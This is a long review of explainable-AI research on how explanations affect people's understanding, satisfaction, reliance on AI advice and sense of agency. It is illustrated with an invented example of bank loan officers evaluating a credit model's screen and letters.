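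People tend to think they know how a bicycle works until they have to explain it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested for this illusion in a lending task. Participants played private lenders on a fictional platform, where a model predicted each borrower's risk of default from seven facts. They explored a table of loan requests with cells shaded by SHAP value, wrote down how the model worked, answered eight questions about its predictions and then saw their score. At each stage, they rated their own understanding from 1 to 7.

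Among 107 online participants, the average rating rose from 4.33 before the explanations to 4.75 after them, then fell to 3.64 once participants had seen their results. On average, they had answered 2.66 of the eight questions correctly, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. A separate group of 40, supervised by a researcher, spent more than twice as long exploring the table but averaged only 2.85 correct answers.

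The test was demanding because it required people to work out the model's general behaviour from single cases, while a loan officer mostly needs to understand the case in front of her. Everybody also saw the SHAP values before the test, so the study doesn't show how much people learned from them. The timing of the fall in ratings is more informative. Online, people's ratings didn't fall significantly after they wrote an explanation or answered the questions, but they did after people saw their scores. A team that surveyed people just before showing them their scores would have found them fairly confident.

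*User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024) measured felt and tested understanding in 149 people who checked online comments that a model had classified as toxic or non-toxic. LIME supplied the ten most influential words in each comment. People's ratings of how well they understood the system had practically no correlation (0.014) with their scores on a 12-question test. The self-rating was a single question, and a crude measure lowers any correlation. Even so, a developer who used it to find the people who needed help would have done no better than by choosing at random. Trust correlated weakly with felt understanding (0.20) and hardly at all with tested understanding (0.03).

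In a review of 97 papers, Rong and colleagues found that explanations improved self-reported understanding but had mixed effects on tested understanding. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025) compared text explanations, text with graphics, and no explanation for recommendations to groups of people. It found no significant difference in either kind of understanding, though this doesn't rule out a small effect.

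How well people understand an explanation can also depend on its type. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, a loan-approval study, Cau and Spano (2025) found that participants understood the information about the AI less well with counterfactuals than with no explanation. They also understood counterfactuals less well than feature-based explanations. Eleven participants described explanations based on similar cases as easy, understandable and quick to compare. A bank that chose counterfactuals because they were popular with rejected applicants would still have to check that its loan officers can understand them.

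### Fitting explanations to personal taste

Several studies suggest that the explanations people like are often not the ones that help them, so when people disagree about which explanation is best, giving each of them the one they like may not work. *Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026) cites work by Tintarev and Masthoff in which personalised explanations of recommendations increased satisfaction but made decisions less effective. *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies* (2023) found, in a study with 231 people, that participants preferred types of explanation with which they performed worse.

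In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025), thirty people received explanations in ordinary language, as maps of important features or as decision trees. They liked ordinary language best and performed better with it than with the maps. But they made more mistakes in a row with ordinary language than with decision trees, which took longer to use. The researchers then built a system that considered both a person's preference and their progress in the task. People made fewer mistakes with it than with a system that only followed their preferences.

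Choosing explanations by personal characteristics looks less promising. Nimmo and colleagues recorded age, gender, experience with AI and five personality traits. Only age and openness to new ideas predicted scores on the test of understanding, and people who were older or more open scored lower. Someone 20 years older scored about one point lower out of 15. Age and personality together accounted for only about 11% of the variation in scores, so a bank would learn very little from a personality test about which screen to show its officers. However, the study used only one type of explanation, so it can't show whether different people would benefit from different types.

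The bank could still let officers choose among two or three layouts that have all passed the same performance test. They could then use the one they find most comfortable without that choice determining how many errors they catch.

### The case for satisfaction

Satisfaction still matters because people avoid tools they dislike when they can, and an officer can ignore an explanation even when her employer makes her open the screen. In *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*, participants often reacted badly to explanations they could not follow. The paper concludes that designers have to consider users' dispositions if they want people to adopt a system. An experiment can easily miss this problem because its participants are paid to stay until the end.

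An explanation that people dislike may still be worth keeping. *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of research on credit decisions, reports that people undervalued explanations even when these made them more accurate. Some avoided explanations that would have revealed racial or gender bias. A bank that removed every explanation its officers disliked might therefore remove evidence of discrimination.

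A different argument is that people may want to know the reasons for a decision, whether or not explanations improve accuracy. Even if the bank's explanations never changed a decision, the refused applicant would still have reason to want an explanation, because the decision affects his life and he should not have to take it on faith. For him, no task score could replace the question of whether the bank has treated him with respect.

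This is a good argument for explaining decisions, but a weaker one for relying on satisfaction scores. An applicant who feels satisfied with "We refused your application because of the result of our assessment" has not learned why the bank refused him. His satisfaction should count only after the bank has checked that the explanation is true and that he understands it. Officers' satisfaction is more useful for ruling out intolerable screens than for ranking the rest. Among those that remain, the bank should choose the one that leads to the best decisions.

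### How researchers usually run these studies

Most studies measure only one or two of liking, understanding and performance, so they are not designed to reveal conflicts between them. Of the 97 papers that Rong and colleagues classified, ten measured satisfaction, about 20 measured how well people and AI performed together, and only one measured both. Nine measured both self-reported and tested understanding. The evidence that these measures can give conflicting results therefore comes from a fairly small part of the literature, and nobody knows how often they would conflict if researchers checked routinely.

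The participants are often substitutes for the real users. *An Overview of the Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (XAI)* (2024) found that researchers commonly recruit participants from online panels. It classifies 69% of the studies in its sample as tests of a new concept, typically with invented scenarios, and only 7% as work on a particular application. Invented scenarios do let researchers plant errors.

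Mangold and colleagues criticise the lack of validated and standardised questionnaires. They also found that studies often evaluate the system as a whole rather than the explanation itself. A high rating may then mean only that people liked an accurate model or a tidy screen. According to a talk summarised by Stumpf and colleagues, researchers can also choose from nearly 250 properties to measure, proposed in 160 publications on classifying evaluation methods.

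### Tests before the bank extends the new screen

The bank has released its new screen in a few branches and is still revising the letter to applicants. Before it extends the screen to all branches and sends any letters, it could run the tests below. The numbers are again invented.

| Test | Who takes part | Result that stops the release |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Run the model again without the disputed entry, on 200 files | Engineers | Any figure on the screen differs from the model's |
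| 2. Answer questions about two unfamiliar files | 20 officers new to the project | More than two take "18%" for a corrected risk |
| 3. Decide 30 old files, six of them with a wrong recommendation | 60 other officers, in three groups | The screen misses the rule that the team set at the start |
| 4. Fill in a satisfaction questionnaire | The same 60 officers | The average is below 3 out of 5, or more than a quarter would hide the explanation |
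| 5. Read the letter and say what it means | 30 recently refused applicants | Anyone thinks that paying off a loan guarantees approval |

The faithfulness test comes first, following Stumpf and colleagues' advice to check that an explanation is technically correct before involving users. The understanding test comes before the real task because the team can correct a misleading phrase in an afternoon. It needs different officers from the real task, since questions about the 18% would draw attention to a figure they might otherwise ignore.

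In the third test, officers should work silently and at their normal pace. One group uses the current screen and another uses the new one. A third group gets the new screen with the link to the letter, but the uninformative sentence "The model took this entry into account" replaces the figure. If this group overturns as many wrong recommendations as the group that sees the figure, any improvement over the current screen probably comes from the link. The bank could then leave out the 18% figure, so that no one misreads it. The bank would next analyze how far officers rely on the advice, which requires more than a count of correct decisions.

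Officers should fill in the questionnaire before they learn their scores, because a poor score could lower their opinion of the screen. The bank should not release a screen that failed the third test, even if its average rating is high. If the screen passed and officers find it merely acceptable, the bank should release it.

Testing the screen with substitutes for the officers would be a particular problem here. Maathuis, Stalenhoef and colleagues (2026) found that end users in finance preferred concise visual explanations, while compliance officers, consultants and developers often favoured fuller, more technical ones. The bank's compliance department should check the screen for legal problems but should not take the officers' place in the tests.

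Applicants don't make the loan decision, so the bank tests whether they understand the letter and know what they can do next. Software that scores counterfactuals can't replace this test. In research on loan applications, *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) found a notable mismatch between the usual scores and people's preferences. One possible reason is that people find a round target such as $5,500 a month more intuitive than $5,257.29, although the lower target scores better because it requires a smaller change.

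Even if none of the 30 applicants misreads the letter, the bank can be fairly sure only that fewer than about 10% of all applicants would, by the same calculation that the team used for its interviews. The rule may also make the bank reword a fairly good letter, because if just 2% of applicants would misread it, there is still a 45% chance that at least one of the 30 will. But rewording a fairly good letter does much less harm than letting a borrower pay off a loan in the belief that he is certain to get another.

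## Measuring whether the user still makes the decision

When a loan officer accepts a model's correct recommendation to refuse a loan, she may have reached the same conclusion herself, or she may have meant to approve the loan until she saw the recommendation. Counting correct decisions doesn't distinguish these cases. Researchers also need to know what she would have decided without the model, so they usually ask her before she sees its recommendation.

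### Deciding twice

In a two-step experiment, the user makes a decision, sees the AI's advice and then decides again. The design comes from research on how people take advice from one another, where psychologists call it the judge-advisor system. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for example, participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw the AI's prediction with a written explanation, and had to select the features the explanation highlighted to prove they had read it. Finally, they made the prediction and rated their confidence again.

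Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, turn such pairs of decisions into two scores:

Relative AI reliance = wrong first decisions that the user corrected ÷ all cases where the user was wrong at first and the AI was right

Relative self-reliance = right first decisions that the user kept ÷ all cases where the user was right at first and the AI was wrong

Both scores run from 0 to 1. Someone who always follows the AI gets 1 for AI reliance and 0 for self-reliance, and someone who ignores it gets the reverse. A perfect user would get 1 for both. Schemmer and colleagues don't expect this in practice, because some of an AI's errors follow no pattern that a person could detect.

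The formulas leave out every case in which the user's first decision matches the advice. If the officer and the model both favour refusal and she then refuses, nobody can tell whether she relied on the model or on her own judgement. An older method includes these cases, so it records overreliance whenever a wrong decision follows wrong advice, even if the user would have made the same mistake alone. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, of which ten used the older method and ten used the one from Schemmer and colleagues. Twenty of the 22 asked users for a first decision.

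Both formulas leave out cases where the officer's first decision matches the model's recommendation, so they exclude mistakes that the two share. In the refused car loan, if the officer makes her first decision from the application form, before she opens the correspondence, she will probably refuse. The model also recommends refusal, so neither formula counts the case, although the bank wants her to catch this kind of mistake. A bank that uses these scores should therefore count shared mistakes separately and record how many of them officers correct before the final decision.

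Some researchers go further and show advice only when it differs from the user's first decision. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) did this because none of the ten students in a pre-study had changed a decision that the advice confirmed. This saves time, but participants learned that any advice they saw would differ from their decision. An officer at work also sees advice that matches her decision, often many times a day, which may well affect how she reacts when it differs.

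### What an accuracy score hides

Suppose two similar groups of officers each decide 200 old files with known outcomes. One group sees explanations and the other sees only recommendations. In both groups, the first decision matches the model's recommendation on 150 files. On the other 50, the model is right 30 times and the officer 20 times. The figures are invented:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
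|---|---|---|
| Wrong first decisions corrected, out of 30 | 15 | 21 |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Right first decisions kept, out of 20 | 14 | 9 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Right final decisions, out of 50 | 29 | 30 |

The explanations led officers to correct six more mistakes, but also to change five more correct decisions about applicants to match the model. These effects nearly cancel out in the accuracy figures, which rise from 58% to 60% on the disputed files and by half a percentage point over all 200 files. A manager who saw only those figures would probably conclude that the explanations are harmless.

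Officers also became no better at choosing when to follow the AI's advice. Without explanations, they accepted 50% of the right advice and 30% of the wrong advice. With explanations, they accepted 70% of the right advice and 55% of the wrong advice, so the gap shrank from 20 percentage points to 15. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports a real case of this pattern, in which explanations containing examples were associated with higher AI reliance and lower self-reliance.

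A score that combines responses to right and wrong advice can mislead in the same way as accuracy. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations improved overall appropriate reliance by a few percentage points. The researchers then tested whether explanations affected people's willingness to follow advice differently when the advice was right than when it was wrong. They found no measurable difference, and warn against reading the improvement as evidence that people had learned to tell right advice from wrong. Any team that reports a combined score should also run this test.

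The small gain in accuracy also depends on the mix of files. Explanations raised AI reliance by 0.20 and lowered self-reliance by 0.25, so they improve accuracy only if the model is right on more than about 56% of the disputed files. Here it is right on 60%. If instead the model were right on 20 disputed files and the officer on 30, the same behaviour would lower the number of right decisions from 31 to between 27 and 28. Researchers who plant errors in a test affect this mix, often without meaning to.

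If the bank had no officers and always followed the model, it would get 30 of the 50 disputed files right. Schemmer and colleagues point out that people add to the model's accuracy only if the right decisions they keep outnumber the right recommendations they reject. Without explanations, the officers keep 14 right decisions and reject 15 right recommendations. With explanations, they keep 9 and reject 9, so they get 30 files right, the same number as the model alone.

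Scores like these need many more cases than the example contains. If the decisions are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the change in self-reliance runs from a rise of about 5 points to a fall of about 55. To detect a fall from 0.70 to 0.45 reliably, the bank would need nearly 60 suitable cases in each group. It can't choose them in advance, because a case is suitable only if the officer's first decision is right. In the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, each person judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine, and the AI was wrong about eight. People's first answers were right only slightly more than half the time, so each person's self-reliance score was probably based on four or five reviews.

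### How a first answer changes the second

Most officers see the recommendation as soon as they open a file. Asking them to decide first changes the task, and Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that this could affect the result. People who have already worked through a case are better prepared to notice bad advice, but they may also cling to their first answer and reject good advice. The researchers suggest this may be why people in their experiment corrected so few of their own mistakes.

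Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, reanalysed an experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Some made a prediction before seeing the AI's assessment, and others saw it straight away. Those who predicted first followed the AI at closer to the ideal rate, but were slightly worse at picking the cases in which to follow it. A test that asks officers to decide before seeing the AI's assessment could therefore make them look more independent than they are in their everyday work.

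The objection matters less when comparing two screens, since both groups give a first answer. It could still matter if explanations affect people differently once they have committed to an answer. The bank can check this cheaply by adding a group that sees the advice and explanation from the start. If this group's final decisions resemble those of the two-step group with the same screen, asking for a first answer probably had little effect.

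A study can also measure the influence of advice without asking users for an answer before they see it. Schemmer and colleagues suggest training a model on cases that people have solved unaided, then using it to estimate what each user would have decided without advice. A simpler method is to give the same files to other officers with no advice. Suppose 70% of these officers rightly approve a loan, but only 40% of those using the system do so when it wrongly recommends refusal. The advice has then changed the decisions of a net 30 or so officers in every 100. This method shows how strongly advice affects a group, but not which officers' decisions it changed.

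### Misplaced reliance and poor discrimination

Suppose the model is right about nine out of ten files of a certain kind, and nothing in the files shows which one it gets wrong. An officer who follows the model on all ten has done as well as anyone could. The usual definition of appropriate reliance still counts her decision on the file the model got wrong as overreliance, because the definition is based on how the case turned out.

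Guo, Wu and colleagues object that this definition mixes two problems. A user may misjudge how often the AI is right, and so follow it too much or too little overall. Or she may follow it about as often as she should, but in the wrong cases. Mixing these problems produces results that seem to conflict. When people with AI advice do worse than the AI alone, it looks as if they should have followed it more, yet researchers often find that most of their mistakes came from following it when it was wrong.

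To separate the two problems, Guo and colleagues start from statistical decision theory, which asks what a perfectly rational person would do with the same information. They consider only cases in which the user's own recommendation differs from the AI's, and define the reliance level as the share in which she goes with the AI. They then compare three scores:

1. The benchmark is the score of a rational decision-maker who picks the better recommendation in each case, as far as the available information allows.
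2. The constrained benchmark is the best score that this decision-maker could get while following the AI exactly as often as the user did.
3. The actual score is the user's own.

The difference between the first two is the loss from misplaced reliance, and the difference between the last two is the loss from failing to tell good advice from bad.

In the lending example, suppose for now that an ideal officer could get all 50 disputed files right. Officers without explanations followed the model 21 times (15 times rightly and 6 times wrongly). An ideal officer who also followed it 21 times would do so only on files where it was right, of which there were 30, and would keep all 20 of her own right decisions, getting 41 files right. Officers with explanations followed the model 32 times. An ideal officer who did the same would follow it on all 30 files where it was right and on two where it was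 wrong, getting 48 files right.

| Out of 50 disputed files | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Times officers followed the model | 21 | 32 |
| Best possible score at that rate | 41 | 48 |
| Actual score | 29 | 30 |
| Lost to misplaced reliance | 9 | 2 |
| Lost to poor discrimination | 12 | 18 |

With explanations, officers followed the AI at close to the right overall rate, 30 out of 50, but they were much worse at choosing when to follow it. Guo and colleagues express each loss as a share of the largest possible gain over the better of two simple rules, always following the AI or never following it. Here the better rule gets 30 right and the benchmark gets 50, so the possible gain is 20. With explanations, the loss from poor discrimination rises from 0.60 to 0.90 of that gain, and the loss from misplaced reliance falls from 0.45 to 0.10.

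An ideal score of 50 is too high, because some errors can't be detected from the file. Suppose only 12 of the 20 wrong recommendations come with a warning sign, such as a letter, and the other eight look like right ones. Officers could then expect to score at most 42, by rejecting the 12 and following the rest. Against this benchmark, officers without explanations lose about 10 decisions to misplaced reliance and 3 to poor discrimination, compared with about 3.5 and 8.5 for officers with explanations. These losses differ a good deal from those measured against 50, but they follow the same pattern. With real data the benchmark is harder to determine, so Guo and colleagues calculate an upper estimate, which treats every case as unique and benefits from hindsight, and a lower one, which groups similar cases together.

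The two losses call for different remedies. If officers follow the model too rarely, the bank could tell them how often the model is right. If they can't tell when it is wrong, that figure won't help much, and they need something that helps them distinguish one file from another. In a well-known experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, people followed the AI too often, but nearly all the avoidable loss came from their failure to tell when it was right and when it was wrong. Guo and colleagues note, however, that a remedy for one problem will probably affect the other. Their framework can't be used to determine whether a user misjudged the AI or herself, and it covers only choices between two recommendations, not decisions on a sliding scale such as an interest rate.

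Decision theory can also show, before any experiment, whether an explanation could improve decisions. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) first calculate how much a rational person could gain from knowing the details of each case rather than only the general odds. In a medical example, the gain was about 25% of the score without those details. They then estimate how much of this gain people already achieve unaided, and finally measure what the explanation adds in practice. They also prove that an explanation computed from the inputs and the prediction gives no new information to a perfectly rational person who has both. A feature attribution can therefore help an officer only by making the information she already has easier to use. The link to the other lender's letter is different because the letter contains a fact that the model never received.

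None of these calculations measures agency. If the model is better than the officer and its errors are impossible to spot, she can get a perfect score by confirming everything without reading it.

### Whether users could have found the right answer

An officer can also do badly in a test because nobody gave her the information she needed. Hullman, Kale and Hartline argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (2024) that researchers can call people's decisions biased only if a rational person with the same information could have worked out the best decision. That person would have to know the available actions, the possible states of the world, how the researchers score each action in each state, and how the information on the screen relates to the true state.

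They applied this standard to 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions. Of the 39 that drew conclusions about people's shortcomings, only ten met it in at least one condition. In one of their invented examples of an experiment that fails it, participants decide whether to book flights with help from a model that predicts delays. They know that the model is 80% accurate and see its confidence in each prediction, but they don't know how often flights are late, and the confidence figure does not take account of whether the model has predicted a delay. If people who see explanations follow more wrong predictions, the researchers may report that explanations cause overreliance, even though nobody could have worked out from the instructions which predictions to trust.

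The experiment by Schemmer and colleagues has a similar weakness. They paid participants 12 cents for each correct answer, so participants knew how their answers would count. But apart from two practice reviews with feedback, participants had little information about the AI's accuracy. It was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers had chosen reviews on which it was right only half the time. Rejecting most of its advice was fairly reasonable under those conditions, so the low AI reliance is weak evidence of a human failing.

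A bank that plants errors among its test files has the same problem. Officers will assume the error rate they know from work unless the bank tells them that one recommendation in five is wrong, and then they will search harder than usual. The bank could use files with the normal error rate, but it would then need far more of them. A comparison between two screens is useful whether or not officers are told, because both groups have the same information about the error rate. However, poor results wouldn't show that the officers are bad at their jobs.

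A study should at least explain how it scores decisions. Suppose the researchers count a wrong refusal and a wrong approval as equally serious, while loan officers think a default does five times as much harm as a lost customer. The officers will then refuse some borderline applicants on purpose, and the researchers will record this as overreliance whenever the model also recommended refusal.

Hullman and colleagues distinguish four reasons people can make poor decisions even when they have enough information. They may start from wrong expectations, misread what they see, adjust their beliefs too much or too little, or choose badly given what they believe. Asking people for an estimate as well as a decision helps separate these reasons. An officer who puts the risk at 15% and still refuses the loan may have understood the file, but she has not applied the bank's 20% rule, so a clearer explanation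 of the risk would not help her.

### Measuring the sense of agency

Reliance scores don't measure whether users feel in control. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) distinguishes the feeling of agency, which people have immediately and without thinking about it, from the judgement of agency, which they form when they look back and ask who caused an outcome. Researchers measure the judgement with questionnaires and the feeling indirectly, through people's sense of time.

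*Preserving Sense of Agency* (Yang, Patel and colleagues, 2025) used a typical questionnaire in a study of household robots. Its six items covered control, intention, how predictable the outcomes were, free will, decision-making and responsibility, and participants answered each on a five-point scale. The 21 participants' answers were consistent across the items, even though they had only read about the robots and seen them in pictures and a video. People can evidently give coherent answers about control without having controlled anything, so a bank should ask these questions only after officers have worked with the screen, and preferably about particular decisions.

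The indirect measure is intentional binding. When people act deliberately and their action has a clear effect, they tend to judge the action and effect as closer together in time than they were. In an invented example, a tone sounds 250 milliseconds after a keypress. Someone who chose to press the key might estimate the gap at 180 milliseconds, while someone whose finger a machine pushed down might estimate it at 270. Researchers treat the shorter estimate as a sign that the person felt responsible for the tone.

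There are two main ways to collect such judgements. In the Libet clock method, people watch a fast-moving clock hand and report where it was when they acted or when the effect occurred. This shows whether the action or the effect seems to shift in time, but it is slow to administer and interferes with tasks that people have to watch. In interval estimation, people estimate the time between the action and the effect. This is quicker and suits more complex tasks, but it gives only the total interval, not the separate shifts in the action and the effect.

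People can't easily adjust binding to please the researcher, but it is unclear whether the measure is useful to designers. Didion and colleagues had people give instructions to a computer, which then acted for them. The binding results suggested that participants felt agency over the computer's first action but not over the final outcome. Yet participants judged that they had caused the outcome when it was meaningful and their instruction was specific. If the two measures disagree, researchers can't use one in place of the other. Yang and colleagues also mention doubts raised in recent work about whether implicit measures predict what happens to users.

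A more basic difficulty in lending is that binding concerns intervals of a fraction of a second, whereas a loan decision takes minutes and its effects may take years. An experimenter could measure the perceived gap between an officer clicking "confirm" and seeing the confirmation message, but a short gap would show only that she felt she had pressed the button. She would have caused the message whether or not she had read the file.

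Questionnaires are more practical here, provided that the bank compares the answers with behaviour. For example, officers with explanations might rate their control at 4.3 out of 5 and officers without them at 3.9, while their relative self-reliance is 0.45 and 0.70 respectively. The officers with explanations would then feel more in control but give up more of their own correct decisions, a mismatch the bank could see only by comparing both measures.

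### Behavioural signs of actual agency

The best evidence of agency itself is a record of people forming judgments, acting on them and changing outcomes. Mansi and Riedl (2023), in *Why Don't You Do Something About It?*, argue for evaluating explanations by the actions users can take in response. In 11 earlier papers, they found only seven distinct interactions with the explanation interface and six actions outside it. These include contesting a decision, supplying different data and requesting an audit.

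A bank could build on this idea by looking for four signs:

| Sign | What the bank records | What can look like it |
|---|---|---|
| Overriding | The officer decides against the recommendation | A habit of approving, or dislike of an applicant |
| Correcting an input | She disputes a false entry and the model runs again without it | Altering true entries until the risk falls below 20% |
| Changing an outcome | The applicant receives the decision she made | An override that head office later reverses |
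| Giving her own reason | She cites evidence that she found and weighed herself | A copy of the explanation, or a reason made up afterwards |

Overriding is the easiest sign to count, but also the easiest to misread, because a high rate may mean that officers are thinking or that they distrust the model whatever it recommends. The bank should therefore use old files with known outcomes to compare how often officers override right and wrong recommendations. The self-reliance score does this for wrong ones. Overriding also can't be the only sign, because an officer who reads a file carefully and agrees with the model has made the decision too.

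Correcting an input is stronger evidence that the officer is making the decision, because she has to find a particular fault. In the case of the refused car loan, she would mark the two missed payments as disputed, attach the letter and see the predicted risk fall from 31% to 18%. If no officer ever corrects an entry, the bank should check whether the software allows corrections before concluding that the officers are at fault. It should also require evidence for each correction, because otherwise counting corrections would reward officers for manipulating the score.

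Of the four signs, only the officer's reasons can reveal agency when she agrees with the model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) recorded separately how often people used the AI's explanation and how often they used the underlying evidence in their decisions. People who used the evidence more tended to report relying on the AI less, while those who used the explanation more tended to report relying on it more. At the bank, two readers who don't know the outcome could sort officers' reasons by whether they repeat the screen, draw on the file or do neither. They could then check the reasons against the log of opened documents, since an officer who cites a letter she never opened did not base her decision on it.

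If the bank requires officers to write a reason only when they override the model, confirming becomes the quicker option and the measurement itself discourages independent decisions. The bank can avoid this by asking for reasons in a random sample of both confirmations and overrides. Sampling also keeps the extra work small enough that officers don't start pasting in the same sentence every time.

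The bank has to check later whether the outcome changed. Suppose officers in the branches with the new screen override 100 recommendations in a month. In 70 cases they cite evidence from the file that the screen did not show, and 40 of those 70 decisions still stand when the applicant hears from the bank. A report to management could accurately cite 100 overrides, but officers changed the outcome for a reason of their own in only 40 cases. Some of the 30 reversals may be good corrections by head office, so someone should read those files.

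## What experiments show about explanations and user control

The bank can find out how many outcomes its officers changed for their own reasons, but experiments on explanations rarely record anything so specific. Most record how many decisions were right, and some add reliance scores. The largest summaries of the research use performance alone. These summaries are still a sensible place to start, because if explanations greatly improved people's judgment, their decisions should improve at least somewhat.

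### Explained advice compared with unexplained advice

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies in which people chose between fixed options. The results are standardised mean differences, meaning the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of scores, which puts studies with different tasks on the same scale.

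| Comparison | Standardised mean difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explained advice against no advice | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained advice against the same kind of advice unexplained | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, only studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| The same, only studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

Suppose officers who see only the model's recommendations get 75% of files right on average, and their scores typically vary by 10 percentage points. A difference of 0.09 would raise the average to 75.9%, which is about one more right decision in every 110 files. A difference of 0.52 would equal more than five percentage points. Most of the benefit of explained advice therefore seems to come from the advice itself.

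Even the small benefit is doubtful. Haag rated the studies' risk of bias with a checklist from medical research, which covers problems such as not describing how participants were assigned to groups or dropping some of them afterwards. Four of the 33 studies were at high risk of bias, and they reported the largest gains. Without them, the estimate falls to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant. The type of explanation made no significant difference. The estimates were 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals.

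In most of the experiments in Haag's analysis, explanations apparently had little effect on accuracy in either direction. When Haag removed five unusual estimates out of 68, the average hardly moved and most of the variation between studies disappeared. An earlier, smaller analysis had suggested that an average near zero could conceal large benefits in some studies and large harms in others. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022), which covered nine articles, estimated the average benefit of adding explanations at 0.07, with a plausible range of −0.59 to 0.74 for the true effect in a new study.

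*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a newer summary, is more favourable to explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone had AI agents find and combine experiments from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. Working with the AI rather than alone helped people more in experiments where it gave an explanation (p = 0.002). Vaccaro and colleagues describe this result as exploratory. It compares different experiments with one another, and those with explanations may also have used better models or more suitable tasks. Haag's comparison is cleaner because both groups in each study received AI advice and only one received explanations.

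### What accuracy leaves out

Haag acknowledges that accuracy is only a partial measure, since it leaves out decision time, confidence and longer-term learning. The more basic problem for studying user control is that people can score well by copying the AI's answers.

In their much-cited *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, where g is a standardised mean difference adjusted for small samples). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

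The negative figure can occur even when AI improves people's judgments. In one of the experiments they discuss, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. Anyone who had accepted every recommendation would have scored about 73%. People with the AI scored lower because they used their control to overrule it in some cases, and in those cases they were wrong more often than right.

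With the same set-up and an equally accurate AI, people identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI's help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. These people probably did use their control well, but the score supports that conclusion only because it exceeds what either they or the AI could have achieved alone. Both careful and careless people could score below the AI's own accuracy.

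Classification tasks also leave out much of what an officer can do with a loan file, such as asking for a missing document, correcting an entry or postponing the decision. When participants can only choose between "genuine" and "fake", the task can't show the benefit of an explanation that would have led an officer to take one of these steps.

### Explanations with and without outcome feedback

In the 2024 analysis, explanations had no significant effect on how well people and AI performed together. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined all 74 papers in that analysis and found that participants usually had no opportunity to learn. The typical study was a single session with no practice, a median of 30 cases and no feedback on which decisions were right. Only ten papers included conditions with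 outcome feedback, in which participants saw the correct answer after each case.

When people saw explanations but got no feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31, 95% interval −0.48 to −0.11). When they got feedback as well as explanations, the estimate was positive but uncertain (g = 0.30, 95% interval −0.18 to 0.48). Feedback made no detectable difference when people saw no explanations.

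Explanations and feedback might work better together because explanations let users group cases, and feedback shows which groups are more likely to contain errors. Suppose an officer learns only that 10% of the model's refusals were wrong. She knows to be a little careful with all of them. If she also sees the main reason for each refusal, she may notice that most of the wrong ones depended on missed payments, and she can then concentrate on those files.

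But the evidence for this is thin. The positive estimate comes from 24 effect sizes, compared with 148 for explanations without feedback. None of the studies randomly assigned feedback, so the experiments that provided it may have differed in other ways, such as easier tasks or more interested participants. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis with each of the other characteristics that Vaccaro and colleagues had considered, and the direction of the results stayed the same. This makes it less likely that those characteristics explain the result, but an experiment that randomly assigned feedback would be stronger evidence.

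Even a real benefit would not necessarily give users more control. In three studies with data on every case, Berger and colleagues found that participants gradually learned to align with an AI that was better than they were, provided they had informative signals. Learning this is sensible, but an officer who found after 30 files that the model usually did better than she did, and confirmed everything from then on, would improve the joint score by no longer deciding for herself.

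### Harmful changes of mind

In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) counted the right answers that people abandoned after seeing an AI's advice. In their online experiment, 200 people judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. About half the participants also saw an explanation based on SHAP. The model was normally 98% accurate, but the researchers altered some of its inputs so that it was wrong half the time. Participants received no feedback.

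On average, each person changed about one right answer to a wrong one and only 0.6 wrong answers to right ones, so the advice did slightly more harm than good. To find out whether explanations contributed, Matschak and colleagues asked people afterwards how transparent and competent the AI had seemed and how responsible it was for the outcome. Those who found it more transparent tended to trust its competence and hold it responsible, and both attitudes were associated with more changes from right to wrong. Among people with similar trust in the AI and similar views of its responsibility, however, those who found it more transparent made fewer of these harmful changes. The paper concludes that explanations have two opposing effects on people's decisions.

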